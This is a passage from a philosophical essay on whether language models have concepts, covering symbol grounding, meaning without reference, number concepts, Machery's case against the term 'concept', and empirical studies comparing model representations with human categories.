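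Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how this borrowing works, and Butlin argued that each would allow chatbots to borrow concepts. On one account, a person borrows a concept by being willing to accept correction. A chatbot might call a marker-pen mark on a user's skin a tattoo, and change its usage when the user objects. On another account, a concept refers to what it tracks, even if the tracking relies on other people's reports. If someone can detect curlews only because a friend mentions hearing them, their concept of a curlew still refers to curlews. Similarly, a chatbot could have an internal symbol that tracks headaches by becoming active when users report them.

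Butlin acknowledged that such a chatbot would have excellent textbook knowledge of headaches but no acquaintance with any pain. If some concepts require certain experiences, chatbots cannot have those concepts. However, Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, clearly understood English and may well have understood "red". Her case supports the claim that people can borrow concepts for things they cannot perceive. It gives weaker support to the claim that a system could borrow all of its concepts, because Keller could touch, taste and smell, and she first connected words with things through touch.

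### Training models to be right

Current models differ from GPT-3 in ways that matter to this argument. After a model learns to predict text, its developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on people's rankings of its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They also reward it for solving math and programming problems whose solutions software can check. Many models also learn from images, and learn to search the web or run programs.

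Developers modify current chatbots so that they give true answers and carry out tasks, and a modification guided by such an aim creates a proper function. Butlin's premise that the system has a purely linguistic function is therefore false of these models. By Butlin's own criterion, a current chatbot can have states that represent skin, and through social externalism it can share our concept of skin. Butlin's argument still applies to a model trained only to predict text.

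Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion from a general theory of representation. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They argue that text satisfies the first condition indirectly. People write about a world they perceive and act in, so the patterns in their writing carry information about it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and can think about it only through what others have said and written. Training can satisfy the second condition by acting as the selection process. When developers train a model to be accurate, what counts as success depends on how the world is, so training favours internal states that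 carry information about it. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in restricted domains such as board games.

On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have far richer data than a language model, but would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world. A camera gives a model more information, but what the model's states represent depends on what training selects them to do. In a later Brains blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that newer robot models are a more interesting case than a language model that only sends commands to a robot, because their training connects what they perceive with whether their actions succeed.

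It remains unclear what training selects for. People who rank answers often cannot check them against the world, and if they prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, training will reinforce the falsehood. The model still has the function of telling the truth, and sometimes fails at it, if the developers' intentions determine its function, but that function may be closer to winning approval if it depends on what training actually rewarded. Butlin's criterion includes both the makers' intentions and the process that shaped the system, so it does not settle cases in which they diverge. The problem is smaller for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

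It is also unclear which internal states acquire the new function. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that training on human feedback adjusts a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations, since earlier GPT models without such training had similar abilities. If so, a state for skin may have formed while the model was learning to predict text, and later training may have left it unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state may survive further training because it helps the model be accurate, just as natural selection can preserve an organ without changing it. But a state may also survive only because it does no harm. To tell the difference, researchers would have to show that the state contributed to the answers that training rewarded.

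Some philosophers would reject the account even if researchers could show this. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models bypass the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text that people have already connected with the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

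Floridi and colleagues agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model's connection with the world goes through people, but they disagree about whether a second-hand connection is enough. The uranium example shows that it can be enough for a single concept, but someone who learns about uranium from a book already has first-hand concepts of metal, weight and danger. The example therefore does not show whether a thinker could have only second-hand concepts.

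### Meaning without reference

A different reply is that a concept need not refer to anything. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, observe that people understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. People can also understand "aphid-sized accordion" the first time they hear it, although there is probably no such thing.

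They argue that even words for ordinary objects get much of their meaning from something other than reference. Postage stamps are usually small pieces of paper, but a country could make them out of glass or track them entirely online. Ants that sent letters might use a chemical as a stamp. We would recognise all of these as stamps because someone pays for them so that a letter will be delivered. On this view, the meaning of "postage stamp" is mainly its conceptual role, the pattern of its connections with other concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Reference is one part of that role, and it matters for some concepts but not for others.

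Text could teach a model such roles because people's concepts shape what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produces. They cite evidence that models trained on text learn some of the right relations. In a study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, for example, GPT-3 was given a few colour words with their numerical computer codes. It could then produce suitable codes for other colour words, which suggests that it had already learned how the colours are related. On this view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like, much as people who did not yet know that water is H₂O lacked part of the concept of water.

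The postage stamp shows that a concept need not be tied to any particular appearance. But the role of a stamp involves letters and payments, and those concepts also have to be about something, so the example doesn't show that reference can be left out everywhere. Coelho Mollo and Millière object to relying on structure alone because, if each concept got its meaning only from the others, the whole network could fit more than one world. Many different networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something else has to explain why ours fits the actual world. In the colour study, the examples in the prompt helped connect the model's network to the actual world by linking some of the words to particular colours.

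Millière and Buckner list other difficulties. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, changing any belief threatens to change every meaning. The philosopher Ned Block, whose work Piantadosi and Hill draw on, also included connections with perception and action in a concept's role. A text-only model has neither perception nor action in any straightforward sense, so a concept in such a model could have at most part of the role Block had in mind.

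### The case that model outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject both kinds of reply. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who mistakes a baseball bat for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so her listeners naturally take her to mean that. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, so what "bat" meant must have depended on what she intended. They extend this to all words, because any sound or mark could have meant something else in another language, and a speaker's intentions help determine which language she is using.

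These intentions need not be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. Her intention consists in the first concept, rather than the second, leading her to speak. According to Hattangadi and Schoubye, a model has nothing comparable, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. They also hold that its training gives it information only about which tokens occur together.

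The claim about vectors is true only of the embedding. In later layers, the activation for "bat" can differ between a sentence about a cave and one about a baseball game. If the activation from the cave sentence led the model to write "bat", it would play much the same part as Sita's concept of the animal. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that neither activation is about animals or baseball, but their argument would then depend on the grounding problem rather than ambiguity.

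The claim about training resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict them. Finding out what a model has learned takes experiments, and these have found features for sums, emotions and what a program does. The experiments do not prove that models have intentions, but they are evidence against the claim that models could have information only about tokens.

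Hattangadi and Schoubye also reply to philosophers who think that models can borrow reference from the people whose text they learn from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she is still talking about him when she repeats the claim. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because it learned the name from people who used it to refer to him.

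Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, noted that someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Other philosophers think something simpler could replace this intention. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Steffen Koch that a model's design is enough, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. This seems reasonable when a model repeats existing names, but it is harder to apply when a model introduces a new one.

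To the view that conceptual role gives words meaning, Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that the same structure can have many interpretations. A model may use "and" correctly, inferring "A and B" from A together with B, and inferring each of them from "A and B". But an electronic circuit called an AND gate has the same structure, and its states may mean nothing more than high and low voltage. The ambiguity is easy to see if we try reading the circuit in two ways:

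| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | False, false: false | True, true: true |
| Low, high | Low | False, true: false | True, false: true |
| High, low | Low | True, false: false | False, true: true |
| High, high | High | True, true: true | False, false: false |

On the first reading the circuit computes "and", and on the second it computes "or". Nothing inside the circuit makes one reading better than the other, so Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that "and" means conjunction only when it joins statements that are themselves true or false, which they think a model never produces. Their reply to conceptual role is therefore only as strong as their earlier argument that a model's other words lack meaning. A language model also connects "and" with "or", "not", "true" and "false" in many ways, which makes its "and" much harder to reinterpret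 than a single circuit.

If model outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are useful. Hattangadi and Schoubye suggest that readers supply the meaning themselves, which they call ersatz meaning, as readers might if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence. But the trail would be right only by luck, and luck can't explain how a model correctly answers a great many new questions. Something in the model has to account for this, whether or not we call it meaning.

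### Whether number is a special case

The objections so far concern things people can see and touch, like skin and coconuts. People and many animals can perceive that a set has about seven members, but nobody has seen or touched the number seven, which has no location and causes nothing. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1973 that if knowledge requires a causal connection with its object, it is hard to explain how people can know anything about numbers. The same difficulty affects theories of representation. If a state could be about seven only by carrying information that seven had caused, humans would lack the concept of seven just as language models would.

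Benacerraf's earlier argument, from 1965, suggests a solution. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. In the table, ∅ is the empty set and curly brackets enclose the members of a set.

| Number | Ernst Zermelo's definition | John von Neumann's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {{∅}} | {∅, {∅}} |
| 3 | {{{∅}}} | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} |

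For Zermelo, each number after zero is a set whose only member is the number before it. For von Neumann, each number is the set of all the numbers before it. The number 1 is therefore a member of 3 on von Neumann's definition but not on Zermelo's. Both definitions give the same arithmetic, and we cannot determine which is correct from how we use numbers. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets or any other kind of object. On this view, called structuralism, to be the number 3 is simply to come after 2 and before 4 in a sequence with the right structure.

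If a number is only a place in a structure, a thinker who has mastered the structure does not seem to need contact with anything else. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar exception for logical words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning they think structure alone can supply. They do not extend it to numbers, but structuralism gives a reason to do so. Structuralism also partly answers the objection from the AND gate. The same structure can still have several interpretations, but a structuralist holds that there is no further fact about which objects the numbers are.

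Piantadosi and Hill mention a way a network might acquire numbers as roles. It uses a method named after the logician Alonzo Church, in which a system represents something by building parts that interact as that thing's parts do. The number 3 becomes an instruction to do any given operation three times. To add 2 and 3, the system does the operation twice and then three times more. The instruction combines with other numbers as 3 should, even though it doesn't resemble a set of three objects.

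A model would still have to learn the right structure. The whole numbers have a first member, every number has a next one, and the sequence never returns to an earlier number. A circle with period 10 lacks this structure because 9 leads back to 0. The network that learned to add modulo 113 also learned a structure that loops, with 0 following 112. Language models come closer, because they combine several circles with information about size and can write numerals of many digits. Like people, they can show that they follow the structure in only a finite number of cases.

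### Counting things

Gottlob Frege would have objected that this leaves out what numbers are for. In 1884, he argued that when we say how many of something there are, we are describing a concept, not a physical object by itself. For example, one pack of cards is also 52 cards. When we switch from one number to the other, the pack stays the same, but the concept we count under changes from "pack" to "card". Similarly, "Venus has no moons" means that nothing falls under the concept "moon of Venus".

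On this view, using numbers to count is part of what numbers are, not an extra skill added after mastering the sequence. Frege later wrote that arithmetic is a science rather than a game because of its applications. The girl who gave her father three crackers when he asked for two knew some of the sequence, but did not yet understand how to use it to find the size of a set.

Benacerraf also distinguished reciting the numbers in order from counting things, such as marbles, and noted that a person can learn to recite without learning to count things, but not the other way round. A structuralist can explain counting as matching things one by one with the numbers from 1 upwards, which works equally well with Zermelo's sets and von Neumann's. The structure makes counting possible, but a thinker also has to be able to do the matching.

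Frege's view of number suggests that a text-only model could have number concepts without physical objects to count. He criticised John Stuart Mill for basing arithmetic on the arrangement of objects such as pebbles, because we can also count events, ideas and proofs. Numbers apply to whatever falls under a concept, including the words in a sentence and the prime numbers below ten. A list of seven names in a prompt has seven members. A model that can count the names, match them with another list, and tell that removing one leaves six is counting real things, even though they are pieces of text.

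Text is not always easy for a model to count, because a single token may contain several letters and so the model doesn't receive the letters of a word as separate items. We can also ask whether a model that writes about seven spoons has the concept of a spoon, but that is a doubt about "spoon" and not about "seven". A person who had never seen a curlew could still understand how many seven curlews are.

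Butlin's distinction between representing a word and representing a thing is also harder to draw for numbers. Anyone can check whether 36 + 59 is 95 by working with the numerals alone, whereas finding out whether a particular user has a rash takes more than working with the words "skin" and "rash". A model that developers reward for correct sums must therefore respond to arithmetical facts, and the text contains everything it needs to do so.

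A text-only model's lack of contact with the world is therefore a much weaker objection to its having the concept of seven than to its having the concept of skin. To have the concept of seven, the model must use its internal states as numbers, by keeping them in the right order, calculating with them and applying them to whatever it has to count. A car's odometer also runs through numerals in the right order, but they can count only the distance the car has travelled.

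## Whether "concept" names a single kind of thing

Asking whether a model has the concept of seven assumes that concepts are one kind of thing, which a thinker either has or lacks. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt this even for people. If they are right, part of the disagreement about language models is about what "concept" means rather than what the models can do.

### The case for dropping the word

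The philosopher Edouard Machery (2010), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, argues that psychology would probably do better without the term "concept". He starts by defining it as he thinks psychologists use it. On this definition, a concept of dogs is a body of information about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most higher mental abilities, such as categorising, reasoning and understanding sentences.

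Information used by default comes to mind in every context. In a 1982 experiment by Lawrence Barsalou, people confirmed that skunks stink about as quickly after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that had stunk up the neighbourhood. They were slower to confirm that people can walk on a roof, unless the sentence described a repairman on the roof. On this evidence, the smell belongs to the concept of a skunk, while the fact about roofs is background knowledge that people retrieve when they need it.

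Machery argues that three very different things fit the definition. Suppose someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar animal is a dog. They could use a prototype, a statistical summary of what dogs are usually like, and check for fur, four legs and barking. They could use exemplars, memories of particular dogs, and notice that the animal looks like a dog they know. Or they could use a theory, meaning knowledge of causes and functions. If they know that dogs give birth to dogs, they can accept that a silent, hairless, three-legged animal born to dogs is a dog.

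Psychologists have long argued over whether a concept is a prototype, a set of exemplars or a theory, and each view has findings in its favour. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, which supports the prototype view. But when landscapers, taxonomists and park workers judged conclusions about trees, they often reasoned about causes rather than how typical a tree was, which supports the theory view. Machery explains these findings by proposing that people have all three for most categories and often use them in separate processes.

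One could reply that these are three parts of a single concept. Machery therefore gives two criteria for when pieces of information belong to the same concept. The first, Connection, requires that retrieving and using one piece make the other easier to retrieve and use. The second, Coordination, requires that if the two lead to conflicting judgments, the person is willing to let one overrule the other. For example, someone may expect grandmothers to have grey hair, yet accept that a young-looking woman is a grandmother because her daughter has a child. This person treats grey hair as only a rule of thumb, so the belief about hair can belong to the same concept as the belief about family relations.

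Machery and Seppälä found that many people don't coordinate their judgments in this way. Between 20 and 80 per cent of participants, depending on the sentences, agreed both that tomatoes are in a sense a fruit and that they are in a sense not a fruit. Machery suggests that a theory of tomatoes supports the first judgment and a prototype supports the second. He accepts that there are other explanations. For example, the phrase "in a sense" prompts people to look for two meanings of "fruit", one from botany and one from cooking, and they could do that with a single concept of a tomato.

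Samples of water share many properties because they consist of the same molecules, which makes water what philosophers call a natural kind. Prototypes, exemplars and theories, by contrast, contain different information, take part in different processes and probably come from different kinds of learning. Machery concludes that concepts are not a natural kind, and that psychologists should speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories instead. He adds that philosophers use "concept" to mean whatever lets people have beliefs and desires about a thing, so they and psychologists often talk past each other.

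Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a commentary published with the précis, Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz point out that experiments that seemed to require prototypes had compared them with a restricted version of the exemplar theory, and that the unrestricted version explained the results better. They also warn that a theory with three systems can fit almost any data, even if it is false. Another commentary cites a 2009 model by Tom Verguts and Wim Fias, who had earlier modelled number neurons. The model judged by similarity early in its training and by rules later, so one system can produce both kinds of behaviour.

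### What might hold concepts together

Several philosophers accept that concepts are varied but think the word should be kept. Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, argues that concepts are a functional kind, united by their role as parts of thoughts. In the same way, a sundial and a quartz watch are both clocks because of what they do, though they have little in common physically. Concepts combine freely with one another, and they let a thinker consider things that are not in view and bring together information from different domains. The visual system may store prototypes too, but those cannot combine freely with other thoughts. Weiskopf argues that psychologists need the word "concept" to state this difference.

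He also suspects that Machery's definition needs the word "concept", because the "higher" abilities it mentions may just be the ones that involve concepts. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Ontology*, also defends concepts as a functional kind. He identifies them partly by their history and partly by what a thinker can tell apart and infer. He links prototypes mainly with automatic processing, not with concepts proper.

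O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak (2024), in *Concepts are Containers*, try to reconcile psychologists and philosophers by arguing that a concept is a container of knowledge about one category, as a DVD is a container of information. People use "DVD" for the disc, for the film on it ("that DVD was boring") and for a title on a list ("pick one of those DVDs"). Similarly, psychologists tend to talk about a concept's contents and philosophers about its label. Carrying everything someone knows about cows into a thought would overload working memory, so the mind probably uses a label that points to the container. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, argues that thinkers can use a concept to access stored information by running a simulation as well as by recalling a belief.

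A concept's contents could be spread over a brain or a network, just as file-sharing software scatters pieces of a film over many computers. A small file records how to find and reassemble the pieces. But O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak do not commit to one account of what puts a piece of information inside the container. Their theory therefore explains what it would mean for a thinker to have one concept of dogs, but it does not settle whether people have one or three.

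A third reply rejects the requirement that information come to mind in every context. In a 1983 experiment by Roth and Shoben, people judged cows and goats the most typical animals after a sentence about milking, but horses and mules after one about riding. Machery answers that these are different categories, animals that people milk and animals that people ride. He adds that when someone rates typicality twice, the two sets of ratings have a correlation of about 0.8. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, argues that we have good reason to drop the requirement anyway. He would classify information by how memory links it, since this determines how and when people retrieve it. He argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories do not differ in any important way on that measure.

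### Detectors and names

Stevan Harnad goes further than Machery. In *Concepts: The Very Idea*, he reports that he has banned the words "concept" and "representation" from his laboratory. Anyone who uses "concept" has to replace it with what they mean, which he says is always the unknown machinery behind some ability, usually the ability to categorise.

He proposes to speak of category detectors, which let an animal do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating it or running from it. Some detectors are inborn, but animals learn most of them by acting on the world and finding out whether they were right. People also name categories and combine the names into definitions of new categories. Others can then learn a new category without trial and error, but only if the names in its definition ultimately lead back to categories that someone can detect directly.

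Number fits this scheme quite well. A child could detect sets of one, two and three, learn their names, and then learn "seven" from counting and from the rule that each number word means one more than the last. A language model trained only on text has the names and the definitions but none of the detectors Harnad has in mind. Its features detect categories of text, and further training rewards it for responding correctly to those categories, so a broader definition of "detector" would include these features. The new vocabulary clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Harnad acknowledges that he has not explained how learned detectors or language work.

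### Concepts as vectors

*Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, by Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), proposes that human concepts are vectors (lists of numbers) in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. Its examples include "accordion", "seven" and "items you'd take from your home in a fire". On this view, a person stores one vector for each concept and transforms it in a different way for each task, such as judging similarity, listing features or giving a definition.

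This could explain findings that seemed to favour rival theories. If the vector for "robin" is closer to "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is, people should find robins more typical. People even find some even numbers more typical than others, although every whole number is simply even or odd. Vectors can also store relations. Here is a version of one of the paper's examples, with vectors of only four entries:

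| Step | Vector |
|---|---|
| George Washington | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Virginia | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| Multiply them entry by entry to store "Washington was born in Virginia" | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Divide by Washington to ask where he was born | (1, −1, −1, 1), which is Virginia |

If the vectors have thousands of random entries, a system can add many such pairs together in one vector. Dividing that sum by one president's vector gives the vector for that president's state, plus noise that doesn't resemble any other stored vector.

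A common format would not refute Machery. According to Löhr, he already accepts that prototypes, exemplars and theories share a format, and his argument depends on their contents and the processes that use them. It would be a more direct challenge if several tasks drew on one shared vector, because that would connect information Machery keeps separate. This is hard to test, since vectors can encode almost any structure. Piantadosi and colleagues also acknowledge that no current model captures everything people do with concepts. Finding that language models and people both use vectors would not show which of a model's vectors are concepts, because all its activations are vectors.

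### One concept of seven or several

Under Machery's definition, a model has a concept of seven if it stores information about seven and uses it by default, whatever the task. The embedding of the token 7 looks like a good candidate, because the model retrieves the same list of numbers every time the token occurs. But the word "seven" has a different embedding, and the model may not use all the information in either embedding.

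The similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected from six models provide a rough equivalent of the skunk experiment. When the prompt labelled the numbers as strings of characters, their size was irrelevant but still affected the ratings, just as spelling did when the prompt labelled the numbers as integers. The models seem to retrieve both kinds of information even when the task doesn't call for it, as they should if the information is default. Spelling had almost no effect, however, when GPT-4o had to choose the closer of two concentrations. That is compatible with default retrieval, because Machery expects people to retrieve the same information each time and then adapt it to the situation.

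Other findings suggest that models use different codes for different tasks. For example, GPT-J's helix captures more of what the model uses in addition than in multiplication or division. In several newer models, researchers could read periodic codes during a counting task, but altering those codes rarely changed the answers.

Whether these codes belong to one concept or several depends on Connection and Coordination, not on whether they are in the same place. People have largely separate neurons for dots and numerals, but an adult who counts seven dots can immediately write 7 and work out that one more makes eight. Some findings from models bear on the two criteria:

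| Information compared | Sign of one concept | Sign of several |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size and last digit of a sum, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The model combines them, and the exact digit corrects the estimate | The model calculates them in separate pathways |
| Ordinary and scientific notation, in Mistral 7B | One probe can read the number's size from both | The model compares numbers across notations no better than chance |
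| Digits and number words, in two models | Units in Llama 3.1 70B have similar tuning for both (correlation 0.69) | Units in Qwen3 14B have unrelated tuning (correlation 0.01) |

The first case comes closest to meeting Coordination, because the exact digit overrides the rough estimate, which plays the same role as the grey hair in the grandmother example. The second case looks more like a failure of Connection, because the model did not use what it had encoded about one notation to compare it with the other. But the model may instead have misunderstood the task.

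Researchers could test this directly by creating a conflict between the two codes. They could alter the activation for 7 so that the part encoding size matched 8 while its position on the odd-even circle stayed the same, then ask the model in separate prompts whether the number is greater than seven and whether it is odd. If the model answered yes to both, they could show it the two answers together. Retracting one answer would mean the model treats the two codes as parts of one concept, while keeping both would mean it has two concepts under Coordination. The intervention would have to be precise, because a clumsy change might only disrupt the model's processing.

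The same test applies to GPT-4o's failed rhyme, which the model later identified as a failure. If it treats that second judgment as a correction, it has one concept of rhyme that it applies badly, rather than two concepts.

### How models organise everyday categories

Numbers have exact definitions, so they may be unlike most concepts. Two studies from 2025 compared models with people on everyday things such as animals, furniture and food, and reached different conclusions.

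Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of objects and had it supply the word for each. For instance, the right answer for both "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" is "moon". The model gave the right word 79.5 per cent of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24.

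The researchers then measured how similar the model's activations were for every pair of concepts, and repeated this with different prompts to see whether the pattern of similarities stayed the same. The pattern from a prompt with 120 examples had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern from a prompt with one example, and 0.97 with the pattern from a prompt with 24. Once the prompt had enough examples to make the task clear, the relations between concepts hardly depended on which examples it contained. Models whose patterns were more like Llama's also tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tasks.

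This pattern matched human judgments fairly well:

| Comparison with people | Llama 3 70B | Older word embeddings (FastText) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two words' meanings are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Picking the same odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Sorting objects into categories such as animals and food | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Guessing would score 33.3 per cent on the second test, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68 per cent. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, which it could learn about only from text.

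For the third test, Xu and colleagues sorted the objects by comparing them with a prototype of each category, but a method based on exemplars worked about as well. The same activations can therefore support both kinds of categorisation, which fits the idea of one shared vector better than the idea of separate bodies of information. However, the researchers did the sorting, not the model. They also caution that models may not use this structure when they write ordinary text, and Machery's definition requires a concept to be used regularly.

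In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped the items by their closeness in each model's embeddings or activations and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' input embeddings averaged about 0.45 and their best layers about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, so size mattered less than one might expect.

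The models did much worse on typicality. If a model organised birds as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. In the input embeddings of most modern chatbot-style models, closeness correlated with human typicality ratings at less than 0.15, compared with 0.38 for the best BERT model. The layers best at separating categories were even worse at typicality. These models seem to encode which items belong together, but not much of what Machery would call a prototype.

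Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score any way of grouping items by adding two quantities, and a lower total is better:

L = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items, two groups of four give 1 bit and four groups of two give 2 bits. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β sets its weight in the score. Groups based on the models' embeddings always scored better than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep richer categories that are more useful for flexible thinking.

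That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The distances come from the models' embeddings, and k-means, the grouping method, works by making this kind of spread small. Human categories would probably score worse even if people compressed information just as aggressively. The typicality result does not have this problem, but it is also narrow, because it depends on how close two single words are and not on what a model says when asked which birds are typical. Xu and colleagues used full descriptions and predicted people's ratings on graded scales, such as how fast different animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82. A model may therefore encode graded differences that do not show up as closeness to a category's name.

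### Keep, qualify or replace the word

Machery judges a scientific term by whether using it helps scientists more than it hinders them. We can apply the same test to "concept" in research on language models.

Everyone already uses the word "concept", and keeping it as it is links the research to a century of work on human thought. Researchers also need a word for what "mom" and "mother" have in common, which tokens alone cannot describe. Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, complained that the two compete as next words although they express the same concept. But readers will infer too much from the word. Someone who reads that a model has the concept of seven may expect it to count seven spoons, when researchers have found only a direction that a probe can read. Definitions also differ so much that the same model can pass one and fail another.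 Shea (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts, so a system without conscious thoughts could not have any.

Researchers could instead state which sense of "concept" they mean. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues write of emotion concepts in Claude but stress that this does not mean the model feels anything. But such qualifications are clumsy and tend to disappear when others repeat a finding. There are also many senses to choose from. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) distinguishes four mathematical approaches, based on abstraction, similarity, functions and invariance.

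The third policy is to replace the word with narrower terms, such as "size code", "last-digit circle" or "category detector". These make clear what an experiment found and discourage readers from assuming more. But some replacements are no clearer than the original. "Feature", for example, has at least four meanings. Narrow terms can also hide an important question, because a list of a model's number codes does not show whether the model can use them together. Weiskopf wants the word "concept" for that ability. New terms also do not settle what the codes are about. Pino and Aguilera (2018), in *Machery's Alternative to Concepts and the Problem of Content*, argue that none of the leading accounts of content they examine works for Machery's bodies of knowledge.

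Whether to use "concept" or a narrower term depends on the claim. Researchers lose little by using narrower terms to describe a mechanism, because they already have precise names for most of what they find. For example, "GPT-J adds with a code for size and remainders" is more informative than "GPT-J has number concepts". The word "concept" is harder to replace in claims about what a model can do across notations, tasks and contexts, because no narrower term covers all of these. It is worth keeping in those claims, as long as researchers list the abilities they have tested.
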